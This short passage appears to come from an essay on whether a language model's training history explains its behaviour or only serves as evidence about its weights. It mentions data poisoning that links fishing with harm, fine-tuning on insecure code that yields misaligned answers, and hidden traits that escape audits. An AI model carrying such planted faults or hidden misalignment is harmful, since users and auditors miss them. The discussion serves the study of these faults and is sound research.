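To tell whether training history is part of an explanation or only evidence for one, we can ask what it would add for someone who already understood the model's weights completely. A tester without that understanding who hears about the poisoned recipes will try questions about fishing, and may soon find a fault that thousands of other questions had missed. Someone who understood the weights would already know about the fault, so she wouldn't need the recipes to find it or to predict the model's answers. She would need them only to explain why the model came to connect fishing with harm.

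Nobody has that understanding of a large model, and the method that traced "Austin" to the Texas features works well on only a minority of prompts. For most outputs, then, what we know about the training is some of the best evidence we have about the weights. An output can also be evidence about the training. Cooper and colleagues treat a long, distinctive passage in a model's output as evidence that its developers trained it on that passage, even when the developers haven't said what data they used.

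However, a training history can be misleading evidence about the weights. Someone who knew that every user in GPT-4.1's teaching examples had asked for insecure code might well have expected no misaligned answers, and the model's answers to the standard questions would have seemed to confirm this. An auditor who read the wolf student's training data would have had no reason to ask about animals. In both cases, the only way to find out how the trained model behaved was to test it.
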